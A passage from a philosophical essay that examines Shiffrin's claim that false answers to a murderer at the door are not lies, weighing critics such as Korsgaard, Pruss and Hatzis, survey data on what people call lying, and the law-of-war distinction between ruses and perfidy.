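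Shiffrin makes a more practical objection to Mills, who suggested that misrepresentation might bring a wrongdoer "back to playing by the rules of the communal game". Most people who reform do so with the help of others whom they have come to trust. Shiffrin cannot see how a general permission to mislead wrongdoers would contribute to that, and she thinks the suggestion is an empty stipulation without an account of how it would work. Her challenge is fair, but it applies mainly to elaborate or lasting deceptions. A murderer who is falsely told that the house is empty and is arrested an hour later has not lost his chance of reform. Someone who believes in forfeiture could also hold that the murderer loses only his claim to truthful information that he needs for his crime, much as Shiffrin limits the suspension of sincerity. The two arguments would then permit nearly the same statements, and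 the choice between them would depend on whether it is better to say that the murderer has lost a claim or that no one ever had a duty to answer such a question sincerely.

### When the murderer asks a neighbour

Shiffrin also considers a case that she says other Kantians struggle to justify, in which the murderer puts his question to a neighbour. The neighbour knows where the victim is and what the murderer wants with him, but she is not hiding the victim, has made him no promise, and is in no danger herself.

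Many of the usual reasons for excusing the householder do not apply to the neighbour. No one is forcing her to say anything, whereas Kant's robber had his victim by the throat and Donagan excused the speaker because he is not free. She is not defending her home or a guest. If the murderer has been open with her, she cannot claim to be answering one deception with another. He has not wronged her in any other way, so a Kantian who wants to approve of her false answer has to find something wrong with the question itself.

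The complicity argument also applies to someone with no special tie to the victim. The murderer would use her answer exactly as he would use the householder's, and she would be helping him just as much by giving it. Nobody needs a special tie to someone to have a duty not to help kill him. Shiffrin's account handles this case more easily than the traditional case, in which it is less clear that the threatened householder would be acting voluntarily.

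But unlike Kant's householder, the neighbour can also say that she won't discuss it, go indoors and telephone the police.

### From silence to falsehood

If the neighbour does that, she gives the murderer nothing and says nothing insincere, so she fully satisfies her duty not to be complicit. Why should the same duty also entitle her to say that the victim took the morning train to the coast?

Shiffrin's account of lying strengthens the objection. If the ban on lying governs only how people represent their thoughts once they have chosen to do so, then nobody has to speak, but anyone who does must be sincere. Someone who must not disclose a fact can therefore obey both that duty and the ban on lying by keeping quiet, as doctors routinely do. For example, when an employer asks whether one of his staff has epilepsy, a doctor who may not tell him can answer that she does not discuss her patients.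 Few people would accept that she could just as well have said "no" on the ground that a true answer would have been unethical and so the presumption of sincerity had lapsed.

In the 2019 reply, Shiffrin claims that one could not ethically provide the information and infers that the presumption "could not govern here". The doctor's case shows that this inference needs a further premise.

One possibility is that silence would give the victim away, as Augustine saw it can when the question is specific enough. The duty not to be complicit would then rule out refusing to answer as well as answering truthfully, and a duty of sincerity would leave the householder with no permissible response. According to Hatzis, Shiffrin elsewhere in the book treats demands for a yes or no, with no room for clarification, as suspended contexts, so she would presumably welcome this addition. It fits Kant's version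 of the case well, but it doesn't explain the case of the neighbour, who can go indoors without revealing anything. It also makes the false answer acceptable because every alternative is worse, which is the same reason people give when they call the answer a justified lie.

Another possible argument starts from the idea that a sincere assertion invites the listener to rely on the words as a report of what the speaker thinks. Inviting the murderer to rely on an answer about where his victim is would offer him help that nobody may give. He is therefore not entitled to treat any answer on that subject as testimony, however earnest it sounds.

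The murderer might protest that he never expected the householder to betray anyone, but did assume he would say "he's not here" only if it was true. That protest is weakened by the fact that a true report that the victim is elsewhere would still help the murderer by narrowing his search. But this second addition doesn't fit the doctor's case well. She is not permitted to invite the employer to rely on her about his employee's health, yet it still seems wrong for her to say "no".

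Shiffrin's account of why lies are wrong offers the most promising addition. She asks which motives people could act on publicly without damaging the conditions of moral agency. Suppose everyone knew that people may speak falsely about a victim's whereabouts to someone who would use the truth to kill him. Would-be killers would lose only information that nobody is permitted to give them anyway. Everyone else could still rely on what people say, and even the killer could believe an offer of safe surrender, because the permission does not cover such offers.

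By contrast, if doctors were publicly permitted to deny their patients' illnesses, a healthy employee could not rely on her doctor to assure her employer that she does not have epilepsy, because the employer would have no reason to believe the doctor. The test therefore distinguishes the doctor from the neighbour without requiring that silence fail. It also meets Pruss's condition, because the norm lapses only where following it would do nothing for the good it serves.

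So the complicity argument alone supports silence, and it needs this further test to support a falsehood. The test establishes only that a rule permitting the false answer would not harm sincere communication. Someone who considers the answer a justified lie can agree and say that this is why it is justified. Hatzis remarks in a footnote that "justified lies" would be another name for what Shiffrin places in suspended contexts. To conclude that the answer is not a lie, Shiffrin has to hold that the presumption does not exist where it would serve no purpose. That is plausible for a stage play, where no one feels any pull toward sincerity. But many people feel at least a slight pull in the murderer's case, and to them it will seem more accurate to say that the presumption is outweighed.

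### Whether trust is really so fragile

Hatzis, a different kind of critic, doubts that lies do as much damage as Shiffrin's account seems to assume, and he raises this mainly against her views on law. In *United States v Alvarez* (2012) the US Supreme Court struck down a statute that made it a crime to claim a military medal one had not won. Shiffrin thought the statute badly drafted, but she had no objection in principle to a milder one, even where the lie deceived nobody, because she thinks lies damage a shared culture of trust. Hatzis asks for evidence of this damage. He points out that Shiffrin demands "more precision and data" from people who say that regulating speech frightens speakers into silence, and he thinks she should meet the same standard.

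Hatzis's impression is that trust survives a great deal, since people lie and hear lies every day and still form honest relationships. They learn to recognise the signs of sincerity, and those who remember their own lies are less shattered by other people's. He also uses the suspended contexts as evidence against Shiffrin. He says they include false statements made to protect someone from a murderer, to protect one's own privacy or safety, to answer an unfair yes-or-no question, and to be polite. He argues that if sincerity were as delicate as she says, so much permitted falsehood would already have ruined it. He thinks calling the contexts suspended does not help, because people's feelings about hearing falsehoods do not depend entirely on whether a norm of sincerity was in force.

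He makes the list somewhat too long by including the false boasts people make about their own lives, such as the one in *Alvarez*. Shiffrin would have the law tolerate these boasts out of sympathy for human weakness, but she still regards them as lies. Without them, the list still covers a large part of ordinary conversation.

Greasley also thinks trust is resilient, and she worries that Shiffrin's argument amounts at best to advice to lie strategically and convincingly. If lies are bad because they weaken trust, a lie that no one discovers seems to do no harm.

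Shiffrin answers both critics by denying that her case rests on predicted effects. She doubts that trust is as sturdy as they think, citing the failure to deal with climate change and nuclear weapons as signs of how little people trust one another, but she calls these passing observations. Her argument is about what it would be rational to trust. The liar acts on a motive that gives others reason not to rely on his word, though as a moral agent he must support the conditions in which they can rely on it. This inconsistency exists whether or not anyone catches him. If his listeners go on believing him, their trust is misplaced, so its survival does not count in the lie's favor.

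This reply succeeds as a defence of the moral ban. Greasley's careful liar has avoided discovery, but he still treats his listener's trust as something to exploit, and Hatzis's observation that people recover from lies does not show that they had no complaint. The reply is less convincing about law. When Shiffrin writes that insincere speech "does collective harm by ambiguating signals", she seems to be making an empirical claim, and a government that wanted to punish such speech could reasonably be asked to show that the harm occurs.

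Shiffrin's argument is also less convincing about reconciliation, where she relies on claims about how people rebuild trust. Simpson observes that her examples include muggers and murderers, and that she thinks decent relations with such people can be restored. It is hard to see why a community that can reconcile with someone who has used violence could not also do so with someone who has used a trick. Simpson allows that lies may make reconciliation more difficult without making it impossible.

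Shiffrin can answer Hatzis's point about the suspended contexts as she answers the rest of his objection. Rational trust depends on whether listeners can tell when the presumption of sincerity applies, and many exceptions need not prevent that. Theatregoers hear hundreds of false statements in an evening and can still believe the usher who tells them where the exit is. But a murderer who does not realise that the householder knows his purpose cannot tell that the presumption is suspended, because the false answer looks to him exactly like a sincere one.

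## Whether a suspension hidden from the murderer can count

Poker players know that a large bet may hide a worthless hand, so someone who loses money to a bluff cannot complain that the winner lied to him. By contrast, the householder's false answer seems to protect the victim only if the murderer thinks the householder believes it, so the householder has to present it as his belief, as a liar would.

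Shiffrin's publicity condition requires both the fact of a suspension and its justification to be publicly accessible, which turns this complaint into a dilemma. If the murderer can tell that the householder has no duty to be sincere, he will disregard the answer and it will protect nobody. If he can't tell, the answer may send him away, but he was the one person who relied on it and he had no access to the suspension, so the householder has lied to him.

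### A murderer who knows he may hear a falsehood

The first half of the dilemma is too simple. Bluffs win money even from experienced poker players, because they know that someone may be bluffing but not whether he is. A known suspension can also protect the victim without fooling anybody. Suppose a fugitive is hiding in one of five houses, and his pursuer asks at each of them. If the householder hiding him will refuse to answer rather than say anything false, and the others truthfully say "no", the pursuer knows which house to search. If all five would say "no" whatever the truth, and the pursuer knows this, he learns nothing from their answers.

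In *The Right to Lie*, the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1986) considers what would happen if people announced in advance how they would answer murderers. They could not sensibly promise to say the opposite of the truth, since a murderer would only have to reverse the answer. They would have to announce that they will say whatever conceals the truth. A murderer who thought they suspected him would then look for his victim some other way instead of asking.

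But the pursuer on the lane would learn just as little from five refusals as from five "noes", and nobody would have said anything insincere. Korsgaard in fact advises people to refuse to answer a murderer who announces his intentions, whether or not they know where the victim is. A known suspension improves on general silence only where silence is impossible or unreliable. In Kant's version it is impossible, because the householder must say yes or no. On a real lane it would be unreliable, because the four people with nothing to hide would probably say so, and the fifth would give himself away by refusing. So a false answer can be some help to the victim even when the murderer knows not to believe it.

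### A murderer who expects the truth

A murderer who hides his purpose, and thinks he has succeeded, is much easier to mislead. If the householder says that the victim took the morning train to the coast, the murderer may well go there. But then the second half of the dilemma applies, because the murderer has no idea that anything is unusual about the conversation.

One reply is that only the principle has to be public. Shiffrin asks whether people could act on a motive publicly, and a motive can pass that test even if a particular listener doesn't know that the speaker has it. Many public rules work this way. Everyone can know that the police use unmarked cars, and can object to the practice, even though no driver can tell whether the car behind him is one.

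This addresses the justification for the suspension, which anyone can examine in advance, including people planning a murder. It does less to address the fact that the suspension itself is hidden from the murderer. A theatregoer knows both that plays are exempt from the ordinary rule and that she is watching a play.

The disguised murderer knows what he wants the information for. If that aim is what suspends the context, he can work out that he has no claim to a sincere answer, but he has no reason to expect a false one. Shiffrin's account allows that someone can expect the truth without being owed it, as the unimaginative improviser's colleagues could. Like the killer who followed a woman's footprints down the wrong road, the murderer has made a wrong prediction, in his case about how an unsuspecting householder will behave.

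The murderer's aim alone cannot suspend the presumption of sincerity. Shiffrin's reason for the suspension is that a true answer would be complicity, but a person who innocently tells a disguised killer where his friend is has not become complicit. Suppose a householder who suspects nothing can't be bothered to climb the stairs and fetch his friend, so he says the friend is out. If the caller's aim were enough to suspend the presumption, this householder would not have lied, but he plainly has. The suspension must therefore also depend on what the householder knows, and a disguised murderer cannot tell what that is.

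The murderer could, in a sense, discover the suspension. If he honestly said why he had come, he would soon learn that the householder was not going to help him, so it is his own disguise that keeps him ignorant. But this reply makes his deceit part of what suspends the presumption, which is uncomfortably close to the forfeiture argument that Shiffrin rejects.

The murderer also cannot find out by asking, as Shiffrin says guests can when they wonder whether their host is being frank. If he asks "Are you telling me the truth?", the householder has to assure him that he is, or the false answer stops working. An actor who paused the play to assure a worried spectator that he really had killed a king would no longer be acting. Kant drew the line at the same point in his early lectures, where the speaker solemnly offers his word.

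Shiffrin could still rely on a weaker reading of "publicly accessible". Her definition of a lie refers to how the context presents the words when, in the phrase Hatzis quotes, it is "objectively interpreted". A neighbour at the window who knew what both men knew would not take the householder's answer as testimony, so perhaps the suspension is accessible enough if an informed bystander could recognise it. Shiffrin's treatment of psychological experiments gives this reading a little support. Experimenters often mislead their subjects, who cannot tell at the time. According to Simpson, Shiffrin denies that such experiments are justified suspended contexts, on the grounds that they would weaken the university's commitment to knowledge. She would hardly have needed that reason if a listener's ignorance were enough to rule out a suspension.

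The weaker reading lets the false answer escape the dilemma, but the publicity condition then no longer protects the person whom the words are meant to mislead. Publicity matters in the theatre because it lets listeners know how to take what they hear, whereas in the householder's case it lets only people other than the murderer know. The condition was supposed to help distinguish a suspended context from an ordinary lie told for a good reason.

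### Korsgaard's argument from concealment

Korsgaard argues that the murderer's ignorance makes the false answer permissible, though she doesn't deny that it is a lie. Her argument uses Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which forbids acting on a maxim, or personal rule of action, that one could not at the same time will as a law for everyone. On her reading, a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone did it. Borrowing money on a false promise fails because lenders would stop believing the promise if everyone who needed money did this.

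Lies in general fail for the same reason, since they work only because most people are sincere. But even if everyone lied to murderers who ask after their victims, the lie would still work on a murderer who thinks he has concealed his purpose. He may know of the practice and still expect the truth, because the householder seems to take him for a friend of the family. Householders could therefore announce the practice in advance without spoiling it. In Korsgaard's words, the deceiver has put himself "in a morally unprotected position by his own deception".

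Korsgaard thinks a murderer can deceive without saying anything false. He might ask a householder whether a friend is in, and give no reason. Strangers seldom ask each other about anything except the time or directions, so the householder will assume he has an innocent reason, such as a family emergency. If the murderer knows this and relies on it, she regards him as deceiving the householder.

Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, objects that if everyone lies to murderers, a murderer who knows that he is one can infer that the householder will lie to him. Korsgaard can block the inference only by changing the maxim from "lie to murderers" to "lie to people you believe are murderers". Pruss argues that the householder does not act on the second maxim. A woman who values learning from the wise wants to learn from people who are wise, not from people she thinks are wise, and a friend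 who wanted to help her would correct her mistakes about who is wise. Similarly, the householder wants to mislead murderers, and he would be glad to discover that the man at his door was harmless.

Pruss is probably right about what the householder has in mind. But his version of the test requires a peculiar world where people infallibly lie to murderers even when they don't know they are talking to one. He accepts this because he takes Kant's "universal law" to be a law of nature, not a rule that people try to follow. Shiffrin's test avoids the difficulty because it concerns motives that people could publicly act on, and people can act only on what they believe about the man at the door.

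Another of Pruss's examples does cause her some trouble. A drug cures one disease but kills patients who have a second, rarer disease, which even well-trained doctors mistake for the first. A doctor who knows her patient has the first disease may prescribe the drug. But if every doctor who merely thought she knew this prescribed it, the deaths could outweigh the cures. Householders make mistakes too. If they may speak falsely to anyone they take for a killer, the angry brother who comes to the door with a warning cannot rely on what they tell him. So the permission disadvantages honest callers as well as killers, though probably not much, since few people seem about to commit murder.

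Timmermann objects that such arguments permit lying to a devious murderer but not to an honest one. Korsgaard had already accepted part of this objection. She writes in a note that her argument does not apply to a murderer who announces his intentions, and that the only thing to do is refuse to answer him. She adds that if he extorts an answer by force, the householder may lie, because a lie can be a defence against coercion as well as deceit. The traditional pursuer threatens the householder too, so this second argument applies to him.

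The remaining case is the murderer who is open about his purpose and threatens nobody but his victim, as in Shiffrin's example, where he puts his question to a neighbour. Korsgaard would have the neighbour refuse to answer, while Shiffrin would let her speak falsely, because their tests differ. Korsgaard asks whether the lie would still work if everyone told it, and against an open murderer it would not. Shiffrin asks whether a public permission would damage sincere communication, and a falsehood that no longer fools anyone does little damage. Timmermann's objection therefore doesn't affect Shiffrin's account, which is easiest to defend in the case where Korsgaard's argument from universal law no longer permits the lie.

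Korsgaard's argument also permits too much, as she admits. She considers a philanthropist who pretends to be conducting a survey to find people who deserve his money. Someone who sees through the pretence could lie to him and collect the money, and the lie would pass the test just as the householder's does. She concludes that Kant's principles cannot rule out this lie, although it would be better to tell the philanthropist that one knows what he is doing. Shiffrin can say that the lie is wrong. Telling the philanthropist the truth would not make anyone complicit in a crime, so the person who misleads him has lied.

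Even Korsgaard does not think passing the test makes the lie to the murderer innocent. She holds that an action wrongs someone if he could not possibly assent to it, and nobody can assent to a deception that works only if he does not know about it. A lender who sees through a false promise and hands over the money anyway is making a gift rather than accepting the promise. By this standard the murderer's ignorance matters because it keeps him from assenting to the false answer. Korsgaard still calls that answer a lie and defends it only as a way of dealing with evil.

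### Whether Shiffrin calls the answer a lie

A reader who finds the hidden suspension awkward may be tempted to take Shiffrin as making a more modest claim, that the householder lies but does not commit the wrong that lies usually involve. Scanlon leaves room for this reading. When he quotes her sentence about the criminal's aim, he adds in brackets that what lapses is "the requirement of truthfulness about one's beliefs". That requirement could lapse and the false answer still be a lie, just as a driver who goes through a red light on a policeman's signal has still gone through a red light.

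Most of the evidence is against the modest reading. Hatzis, citing the book, reports Shiffrin's view that false statements in a suspended context are not, properly speaking, lies, and he includes what one says to the murderer among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her description of polite untruths as "falsifications but not lies". In her 2019 reply, Shiffrin likewise writes of "misrepresentation to the murderer at the door" and uses the word "lie" for what she condemns.

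A note in the same reply fits the modest reading even less well. Shiffrin says that all lies affirm a principle which, if public, would make people unable to rely on a channel of communication they need. She thinks that a false answer about where the victim is affirms no such principle. If that answer were a lie, it would be a counterexample to her account of what is wrong with lying. She therefore means that it is not a lie, and she takes the publicity condition to be part of the reason why.

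The comparison with polite untruths helps less than it seems to, because the householder and the murderer share no understanding of what the words mean. When a servant tells an unwelcome caller that "Madam is not at home", both may understand the phrase to mean that Madam does not want visitors. The encyclopedia suggests treating such remarks as a kind of code. But in a case of Kant's that Korsgaard recalls, a servant acting on instructions says that his master is not at home, and the master slips out and commits a crime that a watchman sent to arrest him would have prevented. The watchman shares no code with the servant, and Kant holds the servant partly to blame for the crime. The householder uses the words as that servant does, and needs the murderer to take them literally. If his answer belongs with the polite untruths, it has to be because of what he owes the murderer.

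### Warrants, norms and threats

Other philosophers have also tried to define lying so that actors and jokers do not count as liars. Several of them, like Shiffrin, reject the traditional requirement of an intention to deceive, but their definitions treat the case of the murderer differently from hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out these definitions.

Thomas Carson's depends on whether the speaker *warrants* what he says, meaning that he explicitly or implicitly promises that it is true. A person lies if he makes a false statement that he does not believe, in a context in which he thereby warrants it, unless he takes himself not to be warranting it. People who answer questions at their own front doors normally warrant what they say. So the householder has lied to the disguised murderer, provided that the victim really is inside. (Carson is willing to drop the requirement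 that the statement be false.)

A murderer who is open about his purpose may be different. Carson describes two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate the highest price they will pay or the lowest they will take, each knowing the other does it too. Neither warrants the truth of his figures, so neither lies. The householder and an open murderer are in a similar position, since both know the householder has every reason to say "no".

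A householder who agrees with Shiffrin may believe that he is not promising the murderer anything. If so, the exception at the end of Carson's definition implies that he does not lie, even if the murderer is disguised and the conversation looks ordinary. Jennifer Saul's version of the definition has the same result, because it requires the speaker to take himself to be in a warranting context. Strangely, two householders could then give the same answer to the same man, both hoping that he will believe it, and only the one who did not share Shiffrin's view would be lying. The obvious way to avoid this is to say that a householder knows he is in a warranting context if he knows that the murderer will take him to be vouching for his words, whatever he thinks he owes the man, but then both householders have lied.

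Don Fallis at first defined a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made where he believes that the conversational norm against saying what one believes to be false is in effect. Whether the false answer to the murderer is a lie on this definition depends on what "in effect" means. If it means that the parties are conversing in the ordinary way and the listener is counting on the norm, the householder lies. If it means that the norm binds the householder, Shiffrin can reply that it does not. Fallis later revised the definition because of examples such as Mark Antony's ironic "Brutus is an honourable man". One of his revised versions requires only that the speaker say something he believes to be false and intend to communicate it, and the householder who faces a disguised murderer does both.

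Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, who do think that lying involves deception, look instead at what the listener has reason to believe. On their account, a speaker asserts something only if he thinks the circumstances justify his listener in taking him to believe it. They argue that Kant's victim, with the robber's hand at his throat, does not lie when he says he has no money, because the robber has no good reason to think him sincere. Alan Strudler replies that the threat itself may give the robber an excellent reason. A man in fear of his life may well tell the truth because a falsehood could get him killed, and he is then credible even though he is not trustworthy.

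Strudler's point also weakens the idea, which Patrick Leland applies to the frightened witness, that a coerced false answer is not a lie. Saul considers people whom a totalitarian state forces to repeat slogans that everyone knows are false. She finds it "somewhat reasonable" to say that these are not genuine lies, but she thinks it unclear whether the speakers warrant them. The murderer, by contrast, doesn't know where the victim is, and he is using the threat to get an answer he can rely on. The threat may excuse the householder completely, but it doesn't show that the murderer should have taken the answer for an empty formula.

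If the definition of a lie depends on what the listener can reasonably expect, the false answer is most clearly a lie when the murderer is disguised, and may not be one when he is open. Korsgaard's argument from universal law, by contrast, permits the lie to the disguised murderer but does not apply to the open one. Someone could combine the two and say that the householder tells the disguised murderer a permissible lie and tells the open one no lie at all. That would excuse him in both cases, but for unrelated reasons, whereas most people who approve of the false answer do so in both cases because it may save the victim. Shiffrin's account at least gives the same reason in both cases, since it holds that the murderer's expectations do not settle what the householder owes him.

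### What ordinary speakers call a lie

Philosophers who disagree about definitions often appeal to what people would ordinarily say. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, Arico and Fallis asked 216 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course about some of the disputed cases. None of the cases involved a murderer, but two of the results bear on suspensions that the listener does not know about or has no reason to accept.

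In the first experiment, each student read a plain truth, a plain lie, a "bald-faced" lie that everyone in the story knew to be false, and a falsehood with a disclaimer. The disclaimers, like "but I hope that you will not believe me", were meant to cancel the speaker's warrant. The students rated each statement from 1 ("definitely did not lie") to 7 ("definitely lied"). Plain lies averaged 6.89 and bald-faced lies 6.88. Falsehoods with disclaimers averaged 6.34, and more than 90 per cent of students rated them 5 or higher. If speakers who openly disown their words still count as liars, a householder who keeps his reservations to himself probably does too. But Shiffrin's suspended contexts require a justification, which a disclaimer does not provide.

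The second experiment, with 209 of the same students, tested a case closer to a hidden suspension. Each student read one of four versions of a story in which a senator running for president gives a series of satellite interviews and says something about his opponent that he believes to be false. The versions varied where the senator was and where he thought he was.

| Where the senator thinks he is | On the evening news | On a comedy show |
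|---|---|---|
| On the evening news | 6.55 | 6.43 |
| On a comedy show | 5.19 | 4.50 |

The columns show where he really was, and the figures are average ratings on the same scale. What the senator believed about his situation affected the ratings significantly more than the situation itself did. In the version that scored 5.19, he thinks he is free to joke, but his audience cannot know this. Students were less sure that he had lied than they were when he knew he was on the news, but on average they still leaned towards saying he had.

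The householder would probably score higher than 5.19, because the senator makes an honest mistake about his audience, while the householder knows and counts on the fact that the murderer takes him seriously. The ratings warrant some caution, because even the senator who was on a comedy show and knew it scored above the midpoint of 4. Arico and Fallis suggest that students may assume that politicians lie, or may have taken the joke for a real political attack.

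The linguist Eve Sweetser gives more direct evidence in describing how English speakers use the word "lie". In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she distinguishes white lies from lies that most people would think justified by a higher good, such as lying to the Gestapo about where a Jew is. She denies that this is a white lie, because so much depends on it, but she takes for granted that it is a lie.

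Ordinary usage does not refute Shiffrin, because she wants a definition that picks out a particular wrong. Arico and Fallis also accept that the best definition for moral philosophy may not exactly match everyday speech. But someone who uses the word "lie" as Sweetser does will take Shiffrin's rule that lying is always wrong to forbid the false answer. Shiffrin then has to explain that it does not, and the explanation will sound to that person much like an exception.

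## How far the suspension reaches

Shiffrin's exception to the rule against lying is small, which makes it less alarming. The householder may speak falsely about facts the murderer would use to commit the crime, especially the victim's location. On any other subject, he owes the murderer the same sincerity he owes everyone else, and he lies if he solemnly asserts something he does not believe.

The householder may not volunteer an elaborate fiction or pretend to be an accomplice. As Simpson explains, Shiffrin thinks such tricks damage the means by which people communicate, and "excommunicate" whoever hears them from the moral community. The householder also may not mislead the murderer about how to make amends. In *Speech Matters*, this covers the penalty for murder and the murderer's own legal position, so the householder may not lie about either, even if the lie would make the murderer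 give up and go home.

### Four things to tell a murderer

Suppose the victim is upstairs and the householder knows why the man has come. Here are four false things the householder might say.

The suspension covers the answer "He is not here", because a true answer would lead the murderer to the victim. It also covers "He took the morning train to the coast", which is more elaborate but still only about where the victim is. If the householder goes on to describe the victim's luggage and the quarrel that made him leave, he is no longer just keeping a fact from the murderer, and at some point he begins telling the kind of story that Shiffrin forbids.

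If the householder tells the murderer "I will help you search", planning to lead him round the barns until the police arrive, he is lying. The statement is about his own intentions, and he could honestly answer "I won't help you" without becoming an accomplice, so the complicity argument does not excuse the offer.

The householder tells the murderer, "Surrender and you will not be harmed," knowing that the victim's cousins are waiting outside with guns. Shiffrin's ban applies most clearly here, because the murderer needs to be able to believe such an offer if he is ever to stop. The householder does not have to mention surrender, but if he does, he may offer only what he expects to happen.

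The householder might tell the murderer, "My own brother died like this, and I have never got over it," when he never had a brother and is hoping for pity. The truth about his family would be no use to a killer, so the presumption of sincerity still holds, and this is a lie too.

Many people who approve of the first statement would also approve of the second and fourth. All three are attempts to save the same life, and it seems odd for the householder to be blameless for one and guilty of lying for the others. The third is different because even someone who would make the offer might feel uneasy about what happened when the man came out.

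Shiffrin's view of promises made under threat helps explain that unease. In her reply to critics, she distinguishes promises that the coercer dictates from promises that the victim thinks of. Her example is a racketeer who demands $500 a week from a shop-owner to keep "the local arsonist" away. If the shop-owner repeats the promise he demands, she owes him nothing. But if she instead offers to give his son a job, she has some moral reason to keep that promise, even though he has no standing to insist on it. She found a peaceful way out by making her own offer, and keeping her word shows the racketeer that he can still deal with other people on decent terms.

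By the same reasoning, a householder who volunteers "Leave now, and I will speak for you in court" should mean it and later do it. If the murderer forces him to say "I promise not to call the police", he may still call them. Prince Saprai argues that even the dictated promise has some binding force, which other reasons can defeat. Shiffrin replies that if coercion and dictation do not defeat that force, it is hard to see what would.

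### The white flag

Shiffrin uses the white flag as an analogy for the channel that the householder must keep open. Opposing soldiers try to kill each other and mislead each other about their positions and plans, but a soldier who raises a white flag has to mean it. If armies used the flag as a trick, a losing side could not safely stop fighting, and its enemy could not safely accept its surrender.

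The law of war makes a similar distinction. The *Additional Protocol I of 1977* to the Geneva Conventions prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means leading him to believe that the law of war protects him, or requires him to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that belief. The Protocol's examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. Jackson's *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts* gives an example very close to the householder's false offer of safety, in which soldiers use a white flag to lure an enemy into the open.

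The Protocol permits ruses, which mislead the enemy without abusing that kind of confidence. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, in the International Cyber Law: Interactive Toolkit, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. The distinction is much older than the Protocol. In 1737 the Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek, quoted in *Law-of-War Perfidy*, found it "perfectly indifferent" whether an army used stratagem or open force. He was known for allowing almost anything in combat, but he disapproved of perfidy.

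The comparison supports Shiffrin on two of the four statements. "He is not here" resembles camouflage, and the false offer of safety resembles the false white flag. But it counts against her on the other two. An army may stage a mock operation in as much detail as it likes, and neither the invented brother nor the offer to help with the search betrays a confidence about legal protection. According to the International Cyber Law: Interactive Toolkit, a deception is perfidious only if it abuses a protection that the law of war provides, not a merely moral one. *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army course text, describes a broader American view that includes breaches of moral obligation, but its example is falsely announcing an armistice, which again concerns how the fighting ends. If the law of war were the model, the householder could tell almost any story as long as he did not lie about surrender.

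Shiffrin's ban is also stricter than the ban on perfidy because it doesn't depend on the result. Perfidy under the Protocol requires killing, injuring or capturing an adversary, and the United States does not accept that capture is enough under customary law. A separate rule on flags of truce is closer to her view. The Hague Regulations of 1907, quoted by the legal resource Case Matrix Network, forbid "improper use of a flag of truce", and according to the Army text, misuse is unlawful even if nobody dies or is captured. Similarly, the householder's false offer is a lie on Shiffrin's account even if the murderer ignores it.

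### Whether anyone can find the boundary

Greasley and Mills also doubted that Shiffrin could draw a clear boundary around what the householder may say. Shiffrin answers that a boundary can be real even if people know only roughly where it lies. She does not worry, for example, that polite untruths will lead to worse ones, because people understand fairly well what hospitality is for.

That answers a complaint about vagueness well. But her account also leaves unclear whether the boundary depends on the subject of a statement or on the use the murderer would make of the truth. Suppose he hears "He is not here" and asks, "Would you tell me if he were?" If only the victim's whereabouts count, the householder must now answer honestly or fall silent, and either may send the murderer upstairs. If the murderer's use of the truth is what counts, the householder may say yes, because an honest no would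 give the man reason to keep looking. But the murderer could make the same use of an honest answer to "Whose side are you on?", and once the householder may answer that falsely, he is close to pretending to be an accomplice.

Shiffrin's wording, about information whose voluntary provision would be complicity, suggests that the suspension depends on how the information would be used. She then needs something besides complicity to keep the suspension from covering a pretence of helping. She could appeal to her test of what people could publicly be permitted to do. If everyone knew that people may fake offers of help to criminals, a criminal who was thinking of giving himself up would have less reason to believe a real offer. A false "yes" to "Would you tell me?" does less damage, since it adds little to the denial it supports. This boundary is plausible, but the householder could not find it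 by asking only whether the truth would help the murderer.

Sometimes Shiffrin's two principles conflict. Suppose the householder says, "The police are two minutes away", though nobody has called them. The truth would help the murderer, because he would know he had time. But it is also part of his legal situation, which Shiffrin wants people to be sincere with him about, and it might affect whether he surrenders. She insists most strongly on sincerity about remedy and reconciliation, and the timing of the police's arrival is only loosely connected with either. So she could perhaps allow this falsehood while forbidding a false claim that he will hang whatever he does now. But the distinction is fine, and the householder has little time to make it.

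### Falsehoods through the back door

The householder could also mislead the murderer without asserting anything false. He might ask, "Have you tried the hotel where he's staying?" The question presupposes that the victim is staying at a hotel. The philosopher Rae Langton discusses falsehoods slipped in this way, which she calls "back-door lies", in *Lies and back-door lies* (2020). *Saying, Commitment, and the Lying–Misleading Distinction* gives an everyday example. Harry's friend John has no car, but Harry wants Rosa to think that John is wealthy, so he asks whether she knew that John owns a Mercedes.

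Shiffrin defines a lie as a kind of assertion, and Harry has only asked a question. If presupposing something is not asserting it, he has deceived Rosa without lying to her. The limits on what people may say to murderers would then have a large gap, because a householder who may not assert that the courts are lenient could still ask, "Did you hear about the man they let off last week for doing this?" If the story is invented, the question misleads the murderer about his legal position as badly as the assertion would.

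In *Back-door Lies and Promising under Coercion* (2020), Shiffrin writes that Langton raises problems she did not wrestle with in the book, and she calls some of her answers tentative. There is some reason to count back-door falsehoods as lies. *Lying is the Most Fun a Girl Can Have With Presupposition* (Cooney 2025) describes a growing tension between theories that define lies as assertions the speaker disbelieves and experiments on what people call lying. In these experiments, people judge some insincere questions to be lies when the questions presuppose something the speaker believes is false and wants to convey, even if people can call them misleading instead. Shiffrin does not have to follow ordinary usage, but her reason for condemning lies applies here too, because Rosa takes the remark about the Mercedes as a report of what Harry believes and needs to be able to rely on such remarks.

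If back-door falsehoods can be lies, the suspension should apply to them according to what they convey. The question about the hotel is then as innocent as "He is not here", and the question about the acquittal is as bad as a false statement about the courts. The sentence "He left town when the prosecutor dropped the charges against you" asserts that the victim left town and presupposes that the charges against the murderer were dropped. If both claims are false, the suspension excuses only the first. If back-door falsehoods are not lies, the householder must instead ask whether the deception is wrong, and Shiffrin thinks that depends much more on the circumstances.

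### Whether liars may expect the truth

Schwartzman asks why a liar should still be owed the truth, and his question is mainly political. Shiffrin treats trustworthy communication as something citizens maintain together, so a liar has broken the terms on which they cooperate.

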